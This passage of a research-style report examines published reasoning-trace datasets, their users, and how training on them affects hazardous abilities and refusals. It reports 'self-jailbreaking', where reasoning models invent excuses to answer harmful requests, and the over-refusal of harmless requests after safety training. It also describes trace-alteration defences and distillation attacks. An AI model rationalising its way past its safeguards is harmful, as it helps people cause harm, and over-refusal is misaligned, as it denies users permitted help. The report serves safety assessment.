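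More of the SFT mix began with Nvidia than the table shows, because Nvidia's questions have spread further than its traces. Another 466,676 samples are Python problems drawn from several collections, including OpenCodeReasoning and the Llama-Nemotron set. The Allen Institute had QwQ-32B answer these again and kept the programs that passed tests. A further 752,997 samples, a third of the mix, are mathematics from OpenThoughts3. Guha and colleagues had taken those questions from Nvidia's older OpenMathInstruct-2.

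The benefit varied by dataset. In a midtraining trial, the team trained an early model on the OpenMathReasoning text and an equal amount of web text, and its score rose by 5.5 points on the MATH benchmark and by 8.4 on grade-school arithmetic. In another trial, with a mix of 100,000 samples, replacing the programming part with Nvidia's SFT code data lowered the average over nine tests from 39.2 to 34.5 and one programming score from 35.4 to 22.6. The team still used some of the code data, because nearly every dataset it tried helped on at least one test, and this one raised the graduate-level science score by two points.

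After supervised fine-tuning on the full mix, further training on traces from Qwen3-32B made the model worse. The Allen Institute raised the model's scores by instead pairing each such response with a worse one and training the model to prefer the better of the two. A group can therefore still use traces in comparisons after training the model to imitate them has stopped helping.

*Motif 3* (2026) describes a much heavier user, the South Korean company Motif Technologies, which built a model with 314 billion weights, of which about 13.2 billion are active for each token. The company included every public part of Nvidia's Nemotron pre-training collection, which after filtering made up about 70% of the model's 12.5 trillion pre-training tokens. It also built its SFT data "primarily from selected datasets in the Nemotron family", but doesn't give a count.

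Motif still had much to do after downloading the data. By the six-operations rule, its pre-training took about 10²⁴ operations, more than 200 times as many as the 32B student's SFT. Motif then trained six specialist models with RL and a seventh, for software engineering, with SFT, and combined their abilities in the final model. Nvidia's open software also helped, as Motif ran its RL on NeMo RL and used NeMo Gym's checkers and environments.

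### Why download counts don't measure use

A download counter would record very little of this. Motif needed only one copy of each file to train a model that it could offer to any number of people. A university class might download the same file fifty times and train nothing, and automated programs can download it again each time they run. The original count also leaves out downloads of copies on other sites and of derived datasets. For example, someone who trains on OpenThoughts3 is using Nvidia's mathematics questions without visiting Nvidia's page.

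Technical reports are better evidence because they can include the training stage in which the data was used and the amount used. But they are incomplete, since many developers don't disclose their training data. The strongest evidence is a comparison between models trained with and without the data, as in the Allen Institute's small trials.

### Who gains most

Published traces are plausibly most useful to groups that have a base model and some computing power but no strong teacher model or data team. The costs support this hypothesis, since a university group training a 7B model saves most of its budget, while a hobbyist can barely use the full dataset and a leading laboratory already has better traces. The added effect of OpenCodeReasoning was also largest for small models.

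The best-documented users fit the hypothesis less well. The Allen Institute and Beike both had experienced data teams and generated many of their own answers. Motif relied on Nvidia much more, but it could afford to pre-train a large model and run RL on many kinds of task. These examples are biased towards well-staffed groups, because such groups write long technical reports, while a start-up that trains a 7B model on the same files without publicising it leaves no such record.

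The hypothesis also needs a correction, because anybody can now download a strong teacher model. Small groups still lack the processors to run it at scale and the staff to collect and check the questions. Published data removes the need for both, so small groups probably save a larger share of their costs than other users do. The largest overall effect, though, may come from a few well-funded newcomers like Motif, which can use the data to build models that compete with those of established laboratories. The pre-training data may have helped Motif more than the traces did. Motif's report gives no results for a version trained without Nvidia's data, so the size of that data's effect is unknown.

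## Testing for hazardous abilities and lost safeguards

A student model trained on published traces could be more dangerous than its base model because it is better at biological, chemical or cyber tasks that help someone do harm. It might also be more dangerous because it has stopped refusing harmful requests, even if it knows no more than before. An assessor has to test for these separately, because they have different causes and remedies. For example, training on mathematics could make a model much more willing to discuss toxic chemicals without changing what it knows about them.

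### Which subjects come closest to hazard

The data most relevant to cyber misuse is the data that trains agents to operate computers. Someone who breaks into a system has to run commands, read error messages, find flaws in other people's code and keep trying. Nvidia's terminal and software repair data contains examples of all of these, and security is one of the nine areas in which Pi and colleagues had a model invent terminal tasks. Contest problems like those in OpenCodeReasoning are less relevant, since solving them only requires writing a short program from scratch.

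The published material closest to hazardous biology and chemistry is science traces like those in the Llama-Nemotron set. According to *Llama-Nemotron*, many of the questions are multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote about academic topics. Answering them takes textbook facts and deduction, but making a weapon also takes practical knowledge of materials, equipment and what to do when a step fails.

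Mathematics is the furthest away, but training on it can still raise science scores. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* describes training three base models on about 20,000 mathematics problems, using either a Qwen3 model's traces or only the worked solutions that followed them. Another version used traces from Countdown, the simple arithmetic game. These are the resulting scores on GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science test.

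| Base model | Before training | Mathematics, solutions only | Mathematics, with traces | Countdown, with traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 44.1 | 48.3 | 63.3 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.7 | 45.1 | 48.5 | 41.6 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 20.9 | 35.7 | 41.4 | 25.3 |

Some of these gains have little to do with science. The InternLM model started below the 25% expected from guessing, so it was probably failing to give usable answers, and almost any training would have helped with that. Comparing the two mathematics columns removes most of this effect. The traces then account for 15.0 points with Qwen3-14B, 5.7 with InternLM and 3.4 with Qwen3-8B. The test has 198 questions, so only the 15.0-point gain is clearly more than chance.

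The traces contained no chemistry or biology, so Qwen3-14B presumably made better use of facts it already had. This suggests a limit on the danger from mathematics and programming traces, which can help a model reason at length about what it learned in pre-training but can't supply a hazardous fact it never learned.

Guha and colleagues found a similar spillover from programming to science. A student trained on 31,000 programming samples, selected for their long answers, scored 47.3 on GPQA-Diamond, close to the 48.8 scored by a student trained on science samples. Selecting the shortest programming answers instead gave only 36.7. When they added the science samples to each programming set, students trained on either mixture scored 52.7. Science traces are already public, so a new mathematics or programming dataset may add little to the science ability that people can already train into a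 model.

### From test scores to real harm

In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that training on a stronger model's harmless outputs recovered about 40% of the gap on hazardous chemistry tasks. Training on general science data recovered much less.

This is the best evidence that a dataset can raise a hazardous ability even when nothing in it is openly dangerous. It also suggests that the effect weakens as the subject moves away from the hazard. Mathematics and contest programming should then transfer even less, but this is an inference from one area of chemistry. The safety tests that Guha and colleagues and others have run on students trained on traces don't settle the question, because they measure whether a student answers harmful requests, not whether its answers would work.

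A higher score on a hazard test doesn't show that a person could do more harm, either. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which novices attempted biology tasks in a laboratory. Those who could use language models did not complete the full set of tasks significantly more often than those who had only the internet, although models of that generation do well on written biology tests. A written test gives the model a clear question and grades its answer, but a novice in a laboratory has to work out what to ask, carry out the answer by hand and notice when something has gone wrong.

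The trial shows that an assessor can't infer how much a model would help in the real world directly from its benchmark scores. It used models from mid-2025, and its statistically non-significant result doesn't rule out a modest benefit or show how much a trained biologist would gain.

Tests for cyber misuse come closer to the real task, such as when an agent tries to break into an isolated practice system, because a model that can operate a computer doesn't need a person with hands-on skills. Testing large agent datasets for hazards should therefore take priority over testing mathematics datasets.

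### What happens to refusals

Developers normally use post-training to teach a model to decline harmful requests. Reasoning data contains almost no refusals, because nearly every sample is a problem that the teacher tries to solve. Guha and colleagues tested how training on such data affects Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the base model of their OpenThinker students. They used 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation, and 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous. A GPT model judged the responses, and the first column below counts only responses that got the worst possible rating.

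| Model | Harmful responses, out of 400 | Harmless requests refused, out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 58 | 11 |
| DeepSeek's distilled 7B model | 122 | 6 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 147 | 11 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 171 | 6 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 222 | 14 |

OpenThinker3-7B, the best reasoner of the three OpenThinker students, gave fully harmful responses to 55.5% of the harmful requests, compared with 14.5% for its base model. OpenThinker3-7B's training data included no safety samples. DeepSeek's model is only a rough comparison because it started from a different base model.

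Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found larger losses across a wider range of models, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights. The base models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 requests, and the reasoning models built from them did so for 60% to 95%. Yong and Bach counted an answer as harmful if it was rated 2 or higher out of 5, while Guha and colleagues required a 5, so the two studies' percentages aren't comparable. Both studies still show a large rise, which chance can't explain with several hundred requests.

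The models could still recognise harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked them to classify the same requests as safe or unsafe, the models were right 95 to 99% of the time. In many cases a model wrote in its trace that a request was illegal, then made up an excuse that the user had never given. For example, when asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model wrote that the user might be a security professional testing defences. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, after the jailbreaks that users write to get around a model's safeguards. It appeared in 20 to 60% of the harmful answers, so something else must explain the rest.

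The researchers also tested whether the excuses cause the compliance or merely accompany it. In 102 cases they stopped the model after an excuse and had it rewrite that sentence until the excuse was gone. A measure of willingness to comply, calculated from the model's internal activity, rose by 3.1 after the original sentences and fell by 0.2 after the rewritten ones, so the excuses do seem to contribute to the compliance.

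Nobody had taught the models to write these excuses. The student trained on the thousand samples from *s1* makes them, yet Yong and Bach found none of the common phrases, such as "maybe the user", in its training data. Searching a dataset for harmful text would not have revealed the problem.

The strongest evidence that traces themselves are responsible comes from *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, which compares students trained on the same problems and solutions with and without traces. Harmful answers increased substantially in all three models after training with traces, and much less after training without them. Excuses of the kind Yong and Bach describe appeared in 67.3% of responses after training with traces, 31.0% after training without them and 6.3% before any training. The paper suggests that traces teach a model to persist through obstacles, and that it then treats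 its own refusal as another one. This would also explain why reasoning models become safer when forced to answer without thinking, which *SafeChain* (2025) found and Yong and Bach point out.

Publishing solutions without traces would therefore protect refusals to some extent, but it would also remove most of the gain in mathematics. Publishing RL environments instead might not protect refusals. In Yong and Bach's tests, some of the models that gave harmful answers at high rates, including one from Nvidia, had learned to reason through RL alone.

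The choice of base model also affects how much of its safeguards fine-tuning removes, so a dataset that ruins one model's refusals could leave another's almost intact. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), ordinary fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics nearly quadrupled the rate of harmful answers in models that had learned safety only in post-training, but barely raised it in models that had also learned safety during pre-training.

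Refusals that remain may be fragile. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that for some requests, the first sentence of the trace decided whether DeepSeek's distilled 8B Llama model refused, and even openings with similar meanings led to opposite outcomes. In GPT-OSS-20B, which is not one of DeepSeek's distilled models, the decision formed more gradually. The paper suggests that a distilled model may have copied the form of careful thought without all of its function, although the two models differ in other ways too.

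This matters less for determined attackers, who can remove an open model's refusals on purpose, as Guo and colleagues warned, and don't need a mathematics dataset to do it. The people most likely to be surprised are those who start with a base model that refuses harmful requests, train it to be, say, a mathematics tutor, and never check whether it still refuses them.

### How far safety samples help

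A small number of safety samples can restore most of the lost refusals. Yong and Bach retrained the 7B student on the thousand samples from *s1* plus 50 new ones, each containing a harmful request and a trace that reasons about safety policies before refusing. The new student refused more than 95% of harmful requests and did as well as before on science and mathematics tests. It still wrote excuses in about 37% of the traces that ended safely, but did not act on them.

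The number of safety samples needed varies with the method. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared safety training with 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 samples on DeepSeek's distilled 7B Qwen model. It found that about 1,000 were enough for strong safety, without any loss of reasoning ability.

Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron set has far more safety samples than either, at 31,426, but they are one in every 1,050 samples, compared with 50 in every 1,050 in Yong and Bach's mix. It isn't known whether the share or the absolute number matters more when the rest of the data grows to millions of samples.

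A model could also learn from the safety samples to refuse when it answers directly, but its reasoning could still lead it to comply when it thinks first. Most of the safety samples probably have no reasoning traces, since *Llama-Nemotron* mentions them in its account of how Nvidia made the samples without reasoning. The paper's benchmarks cover reasoning, instruction following, tool use and chat, but not refusals, so its scores don't measure whether the safety samples worked. Anyone who downloads only the mathematics or programming part gets no safety samples.

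Traces in the safety samples also seem to protect other abilities. In *SafeChain*, fine-tuning two of DeepSeek's distilled models on safety samples made them safer whether or not the samples had traces. Only the samples without traces made the models worse at mathematics and programming.

Having the student write the safety traces itself may help further. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that this cut Qwen3-8B's average rate of harmful answers from 19.57% to 4.50%, with little or no loss in reasoning. The benefit was less clear for DeepSeek's distilled 8B model. Its rate was 19.09% after training on self-written samples and 13.59% after training on STAR-1, the dataset from which Yong and Bach took their 50 samples. But STAR-1 lowered the model's average reasoning score from 67.68 to 64.51, while the self-written samples left it almost unchanged at 67.57. The two datasets also differ in ways other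 than authorship, so authorship may not fully explain these results.

Training on safety samples can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), DeepSeek's distilled 7B Qwen model refused 1.6% of harmless requests, while a version trained on STAR-1 refused 36.4% and one trained with another method refused 41.2%. Such a model would be irritating to use, and people might remove its safeguards in response. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* found that mixing in harmless requests with helpful answers limits these refusals. In the first paper, the safety-trained versions also remained unreliable when a harmful aim was spread across a long text and the model had to piece it together.

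Badly chosen safety samples can do harm. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), training small models on a teacher's refusals made them easier to jailbreak and worse at grade-school mathematics. Removing the borderline refusals from the data improved safety considerably, but the mathematics scores did not recover. A publisher that adds safety samples to a dataset therefore still has to test a student model trained on them.

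### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model might also pick up its teacher's preferences or biases from text that never mentions them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In one experiment, they instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed everything except the numbers from its output and trained a student on them. The student then chose cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

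In the experiments, the effect depended on the teacher and the student starting from the same model. The teacher is that model with slightly altered weights, so some of its numbers differ slightly from those the original would have written. A student that starts from the same model may reproduce those numbers most easily by making the same alteration, which also brings the love of cats. A student with different weights would have to change in some other way, and there is no reason to expect that change to bring the preference too.

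A Qwen or Llama student of DeepSeek-R1 does not meet this condition, because DeepSeek-R1 started from DeepSeek's own base model. A Qwen2.5 student trained on OpenMathReasoning comes closer. QwQ-32B generated some of that dataset's traces and belongs to the same model line as Qwen2.5, so the student and this teacher might share most of their history. An assessor has to check the condition for each teacher in a dataset.

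Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only with partial fine-tuning, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the width of the thin tables that partial fine-tuning trains and on the instructions the student saw. With tables 32 columns wide, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about animals, up from 8.9%, when the test used the same standing instruction as the training, but in only 12.9% without that instruction. They saw no effect in Llama 3.1. Large companies usually train all the weights, so on this evidence hobbyists and university groups who use partial fine-tuning to save money are more exposed.

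Other evidence shows that using different starting models for teacher and student does not fully prevent traits from passing between them. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, researchers told a Qwen teacher that it was another model, such as GPT, and trained a student from Google's Gemma family on its output after removing every mention of the assigned name. With 100,000 samples, the student still ranked GPT first when tested on its identity, and the four other identities they tried also transferred. Preferences for animals and plants transferred between the families more weakly, but the effect grew with the amount of data. The small size of Nief and colleagues' datasets, 10,000 samples each compared with millions in Nvidia's collections, may partly explain why they found the effect so fragile.

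The traits in these experiments are preferences and names that the researchers deliberately gave the teachers. The natural equivalent in published traces would be something like a political slant. Nvidia removed nationalistic phrases from the Nano data, but this work suggests that some of the slant could survive such a filter. An assessor can check by asking the student and its base model the same politically sensitive questions.

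### A test plan

An assessor can test for hazardous abilities and lost safeguards with one set of trained models. In the basic experiment, the assessor trains a reference student on the dataset and compares it with its base model, first with both models as they are and then with refusals removed from both.

1. **Train the reference student.** The base model should be one that people are likely to use and that still refuses harmful requests. A second base model from another family would show whether the result depends on the choice. If the budget allows, another student trained on the same problems without traces can show what the traces contribute. Training has to continue long enough. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Qwen3-14B scored 46.8 on GPQA-Diamond after one pass over the mathematics traces, hardly better than before training, and 63.3 after eight passes. An assessor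 who stopped after one pass would have missed nearly all of the effect on science.

2. **Run the hazard tests.** The student and the base model take the same tests of biological, chemical and cyber ability, with the same length limits. Testing the teacher and the best open model of similar size as well makes it possible to calculate the gap recovered and the added effect. Specialists should run these tests under controlled access and keep the answers private.

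3. **Run the refusal tests.** Both models get harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful, several times each, since one sentence at the start of a trace can change the outcome. If the model can answer with or without thinking, the assessor should test both modes. The results should state how bad an answer has to be to count as harmful, because that choice alone can change the rate a great deal.

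4. **Repeat the hazard tests with refusals removed.** This step separates ability from willingness. Suppose the base model could solve 30 of 100 hazardous tasks but refuses 80% of them, and that the student could solve the same 30 but refuses only 20%. If refusals fall evenly across the tasks, the base model scores 6 and the student scores 24. The student seems four times as capable, although its ability hasn't changed. With refusals removed, both score 30.

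Removing refusals can also damage a model. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found that it noticeably reduced general ability, so the score afterwards may be too low. The assessor should give both models an ordinary science or programming test before and after the removal. If one model's score drops much more than the other's, the comparison is no longer fair.

Grading is the weakest part of the hazard tests. Kaunismaa and colleagues inserted mistakes into answers and found that a grader that counts expected technical terms caught only 10.5% of them. A grader that compares answers on each main part of the task caught 50.9%. Choosing the longer answer agreed with human experts 72% of the time, compared with 75% for counting terms. Students trained on traces often write longer answers, so careless grading could count extra length as extra ability. Keeping the answers to a similar length helps,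 as does having experts check a sample.

A student's score can also depend on how a question is worded. Guha and colleagues gave reasoning models several versions of a simple puzzle that differed only in incidental details. One 32B student got nearly every attempt right on some versions and nearly every attempt wrong on another. A hazard test with only one version of each question could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate a student's abilities.

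A student model can outperform its teacher on a specialised skill, so a low score for the teacher isn't a reason to skip testing the student. In another experiment, Guha and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 classify the political direction of US Supreme Court opinions and kept only the traces that agreed with its most common answer, without any expert correcting the data. A 7B student trained on those traces was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 73.9% for DeepSeek-R1, though this was a narrow classification task.

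If the student answers more harmful requests but shows no more ability once the refusals are gone, the problem is the lost safeguards, and the assessor should retrain it with safety samples and test it again. If its hazard scores rise even after accounting for refusals, safety samples won't solve the problem, because a user can undo their effect. The assessor then needs experts to decide, before the results come in, at what level a model begins to give real help. If the student comes near that level, only a trial with people can directly show whether they can do more with the model than without it.

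## Choosing what to publish, and checking which rules apply

A publisher that has test results has several options between releasing everything and releasing nothing. It can remove some topics, restrict who gets the files, delay the release, leave out the traces, publish only problems and checkers, or alter the traces so that models learn less from them. These options stop different people, and most hinder small groups more than large ones.

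### Releasing less than everything

Publishers can divide a dataset by subject, unlike a model's weights, so they can remove hazardous subjects and keep the rest. This stops the data from directly teaching toxic chemistry, for example. But it is hard to know how much to remove. Kaunismaa and colleagues' student models got better at hazardous chemistry by training on harmless answers, so a filter for openly dangerous text would miss much of the effect. A cautious publisher would have to remove ordinary chemistry too, which would make the dataset less useful for building a chemistry tutor. Removing all the science from the Llama-Nemotron set would cut 18% of its traces. Some science ability would still spread, because mathematics traces alone can make a base model better at using facts it already has.

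With restricted access, people apply for the files, prove who they are and agree not to pass them on. This deters casual misuse and gives the publisher a list of holders. It also slows down researchers, shuts out hobbyists with no institution behind them, and obstructs derived datasets such as OpenThoughts3. The restriction fails once a single holder leaks a copy. An approved user could also publish the weights of a student model trained on the files, or have the student write new samples. Something similar already happens with closed models, as *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that foreign groups have bought logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts. Restricted access therefore suits a specialised dataset with a few dozen users better than a general one with thousands.

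Delaying publication reduces how much capability the traces add, because open models improve in the meantime, but small groups lose the months in which the data would have helped them most. A delay doesn't make a hazardous ability less hazardous, so it achieves little unless somebody uses the time, for example to test student models or to fix software flaws that a student might find. A fixed release date is also a poor choice, because nobody knows how fast open models will catch up. A publisher could instead promise to release the traces once an open model matches the student on the same tests.

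Leaving out the traces removes most of the benefit on difficult problems, as the AIME scores from Gao and colleagues indicate, but training on the data then weakens refusals less. The omission hurts everyone who wants to train a reasoning model and can't run a teacher. People who can run one can easily replace the missing traces by having it solve the same problems and keeping the traces that end in the published answers. In some subjects the answer itself is the dangerous part, so leaving out the traces protects very little.

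A publisher can release only the problems and checkers, withholding everything the teacher model generated. For OpenCodeReasoning, this would mean releasing the questions, with unit tests where they exist. When the teacher is open, a company could afford to regenerate the traces, and a well-funded laboratory might hardly notice their absence because it can use the problems and checkers for RL. This option would therefore mostly hold back those with the least computing power, mainly university groups and hobbyists.

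### Altering the traces

Researchers developed methods of altering traces for companies that sell access to a model and want customers to read its reasoning without training on it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) puts the aim as two conditions:

$$\text{Acc}(S_{\text{clean}}) - \text{Acc}(S_{\text{altered}}) > \delta \qquad\qquad \text{Acc}(T) - \text{Acc}(T_{\text{altered}}) \le \epsilon$$

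The first measures how much accuracy students lose when they are trained on altered traces instead of the originals, and this loss, δ, should be large. The second measures how much accuracy the teacher loses after the alteration, and this loss, ε, should be small.

The first such method for reasoning traces came from Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*. It changes how the teacher picks each token *y*, by giving every candidate this score:

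$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{\log p_{\text{teacher}}(y)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\frac{\log p_{\theta+hg}(y) - \log p_{\theta}(y)}{h}$$

The first term keeps the text plausible, with τ controlling how random the choice is. The second uses a small stand-in student with weights θ. The direction *g* is the one in which changing those weights makes the stand-in worse at the task most quickly, and *h* is a tiny step in that direction. A token gets a bonus if the worsened stand-in gives it a higher probability than the original does, because learning to write such tokens moves a student's weights in the same direction. The number λ sets the strength of the effect.

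In one test, the teacher model could keep 70% accuracy while its traces made a student model perform worse than it did with no training. Making the teacher's choices more random had the same effect only once the teacher's accuracy had dropped to 20%.

*Answer-then-Edit* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with two others. The first, DOGe, retrains the teacher's last layer so that its output misleads students. The second, the paper's own method, lets the teacher answer normally, reduces the trace to an outline, merges some steps and has the teacher write up the result in dense prose. The teacher in these tests was DeepSeek's distilled 7B Qwen model, and the student in the table is a 1.5B Qwen model.

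| Traces | Grade-school arithmetic: teacher | Student | MATH: teacher | Student | MMLU-Pro: teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90.7 | 74.2 | 73.2 | 44.3 | 50.8 | 31.3 |
| Antidistillation sampling | 71.7 | 38.9 | 56.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| DOGe | 91.8 | 72.8 | 73.5 | 41.0 | 50.3 | 28.1 |
| Outline and rewrite | 90.7 | 11.2 | 73.2 | 12.5 | 50.8 | 12.0 |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's score by 17 to 19 points, which few companies would accept in a product. DOGe barely lowered the teacher's score, but it also barely affected the student. The outline method copies final answers over unchanged, and the teacher's score counts only those answers, so the method appears to hinder the student without hurting the teacher. But it deliberately suppresses intermediate steps, so someone who wants to check the reasoning loses the steps they need.

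Li and colleagues also had a ChatGPT model rate how natural the traces were. The ratings fell by at most 6.2% with the outline method and by 27.2 to 46.8% with antidistillation sampling. The ratings don't test whether a trace leaves out the argument, which even smooth prose can do. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) shows that the sampled traces can contain meaningless fragments and mix languages even where the final answer is right. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman (2026) also found repetition, and proposes removing selected steps whose content the rest of the trace repeats.

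Three other students trained on the outline traces scored between 4.5% and 9.0% on MMLU-Pro. Guessing would score roughly 10%, because most of the questions have ten options, so training seems to have damaged these models rather than merely failing to teach them. Anyone who tests such a student will notice and discard the data.

The experiment most like a dataset release is in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025). They rewrote the traces in two public datasets from Bespoke Labs and OpenThoughts, deleting self-talk such as "wait" and moving each intermediate conclusion ahead of the steps that lead to it. Self-talk has a large influence on supervised fine-tuning because student models assign it low probability. A person can still follow a proof in the new order, but a model that writes in that order has to state each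 conclusion before working it out. The paper's scores are averages over MATH500, AIME 2024, LiveCodeBench and GPQA-Diamond.

| Training data | Student | Original traces | Altered traces | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke Labs, 17,000 samples | 1.5B | 32.4 | 25.9 | 6.5 |
| Bespoke Labs, 17,000 samples | 7B | 49.9 | 42.3 | 7.7 |
| Bespoke Labs, 17,000 samples | 14B | 60.8 | 49.8 | 11.0 |
| Bespoke Labs, 17,000 samples | 32B | 69.8 | 63.7 | 6.1 |
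| OpenThoughts, 114,000 samples | 7B | 56.1 | 43.6 | 12.5 |

The altered traces stayed readable, and most of the 31 people surveyed found them about as informative as the originals. Students trained on them scored between 9% and 22% lower. More data didn't make up for the loss, since the 7B student did worse with 114,000 altered samples than with 17,000 original ones. Using a larger base model did help, and the 32B student trained on altered traces outscored the 14B student trained on the originals. A determined user can therefore overcome the alteration with some extra computing power, but a hobbyist who can't train a larger model has no way around it.

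Even that effect may not last. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that low to mild alteration largely stopped mattering once the student went through RL, although they tested only small models on mathematics.

Altering traces also makes little sense for a dataset that people are supposed to train on. The changes harm a university's student model as much as a criminal's, and anybody can generate unaltered traces if the teacher model is open. Altering traces could suit a company that wants outsiders to read a closed model's reasoning, for instance to study it, but the company should expect this to slow imitation at most.

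### The arguments for release and for restriction

Reproducible research is the most concrete argument for full release. Guha and colleagues could rank OpenCodeReasoning's questions against 26 other sources because they could download the data. The best reply is that vetted researchers could do the same work under restricted access. That would preserve some of this research, but the publisher would choose who may check its claims and might turn away the people with the most awkward questions.

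A related argument for publishing is that readers can inspect a public dataset for leaked test problems, political slant or hazardous text. Reading the data can't reveal everything that training on it will do, as Yong and Bach found when they searched the *s1* samples for their student model's excuses. But their search did rule out simple copying as the explanation, and they could not have done it on a private dataset.

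Public data also lets newcomers build models without relying on a few companies, as Motif did. Lambert warns in Interconnects that if American rules drove out nearly all Chinese open models, Western academics and small companies would have no immediate substitute. He expects that building one and getting it adopted would take more than six months. Nvidia's data partly moves the dependence elsewhere, since Chinese models wrote much of it and Nvidia profits when people train on it. But anyone who has already downloaded a dataset can keep using it if its publisher changes its plans, which may not be true of a paid service.

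The main argument for restriction is that a release is permanent. If somebody discovers a year later that the data helps with cyberattacks, the publisher can't recall it. But this is true of every publication, so the strength of the argument depends on how much harm the release could do. And if the teacher's weights are already public, withholding its traces doesn't undo that release.

The publisher also can't control who trains on the data or what safeguards they add. The Frontier Model Forum is particularly worried about programming, because a distilled model can retain strong coding abilities while learning little or none of its teacher's safety training. The Forum adds that mathematical and scientific reasoning may matter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best counterargument is that a malicious user can already take a capable open model and remove its refusals.

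Both replies to the case for restriction assume that a comparable open model exists, so they work well for data from DeepSeek-R1 but not for data from a closed model far ahead of every open one. Disagreements about a particular dataset are therefore often about which model generated it and what subject it covers, and tests can partly settle them.

### US export controls and action on distillation

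The Export Administration Regulations, the US Commerce Department's rules on sending goods, software and technical information abroad, exclude most published information. Under section 734.7, a file counts as published if it is on a website open to the public and the publisher doesn't restrict people from sharing it. Some encryption software and some files for making firearms remain covered even when published. A public dataset of contest solutions therefore falls outside these controls, even when a Chinese laboratory downloads it.

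Restricting access to make a release safer could change this. If the publisher vets applicants and forbids them to share the files, the data may no longer count as published. The publisher would then have to work out whether sending it to a particular country or company requires a licence, a step that full release avoids. Contest problems usually wouldn't need a licence, but the publisher would still have to check for embargoed countries and blacklisted companies.

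A January 2025 rule extended export controls to some model weights. It applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, exempted published weights, and did not add a similar control on training data. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. In December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach three export measures to the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that these concern chips and chipmaking equipment. A publisher should still check the rules in force on the day of release.

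American action on distillation in 2026 has focused on foreign companies that extract abilities from closed American models. In a memo to federal agencies on 23 April, the White House science office accused mostly China-based groups of doing this through proxy accounts and jailbreaks, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The office promised to share information and help companies coordinate, commitments that the security and law publication Lawfare called underwhelming.

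In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA followed with a joint advisory. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI among the accused. All of these except StepFun developed models used as teachers for Nvidia's collections. Alibaba's model is Qwen.

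The advisory doesn't make it illegal to use their open models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any of these developers on the Entity List, its export blacklist, over distillation. A listing would restrict what people may supply to a company, but it would not by itself stop anyone from using weights the company already published.

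The most developed bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. According to Legisletter's summary, *H.R. 8283*, the bill covers closed-source models, whose weights are private and which outsiders can use only through a service the owner controls. The offence is to evade the owner's access controls and query such a model in order to copy it or train a competitor. The government would identify offenders and consider blacklisting or sanctioning them, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

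The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April (Congressional Budget Office, *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). It apparently had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen was still urging the government to pass it (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). A second, bipartisan bill from October would have a federal agency write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

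None of this applies to data that a publisher generated with an open model under that model's licence. A publisher who obtained closed-model traces from someone else has more reason to worry. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objects that the House bill's definition of extraction is too broad because it relies heavily on breaches of terms of service. If that wording stays in the bill, the publisher would need to know how its supplier got the traces.

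Licences are a separate check on permission to use the data, including both the questions and the traces. DeepSeek-R1's licence does not prevent this use.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the provider, meaning whoever puts the model on the European market. The provider must write technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider that releases its model openly can skip much of the documentation, but not the copyright policy or the summary.

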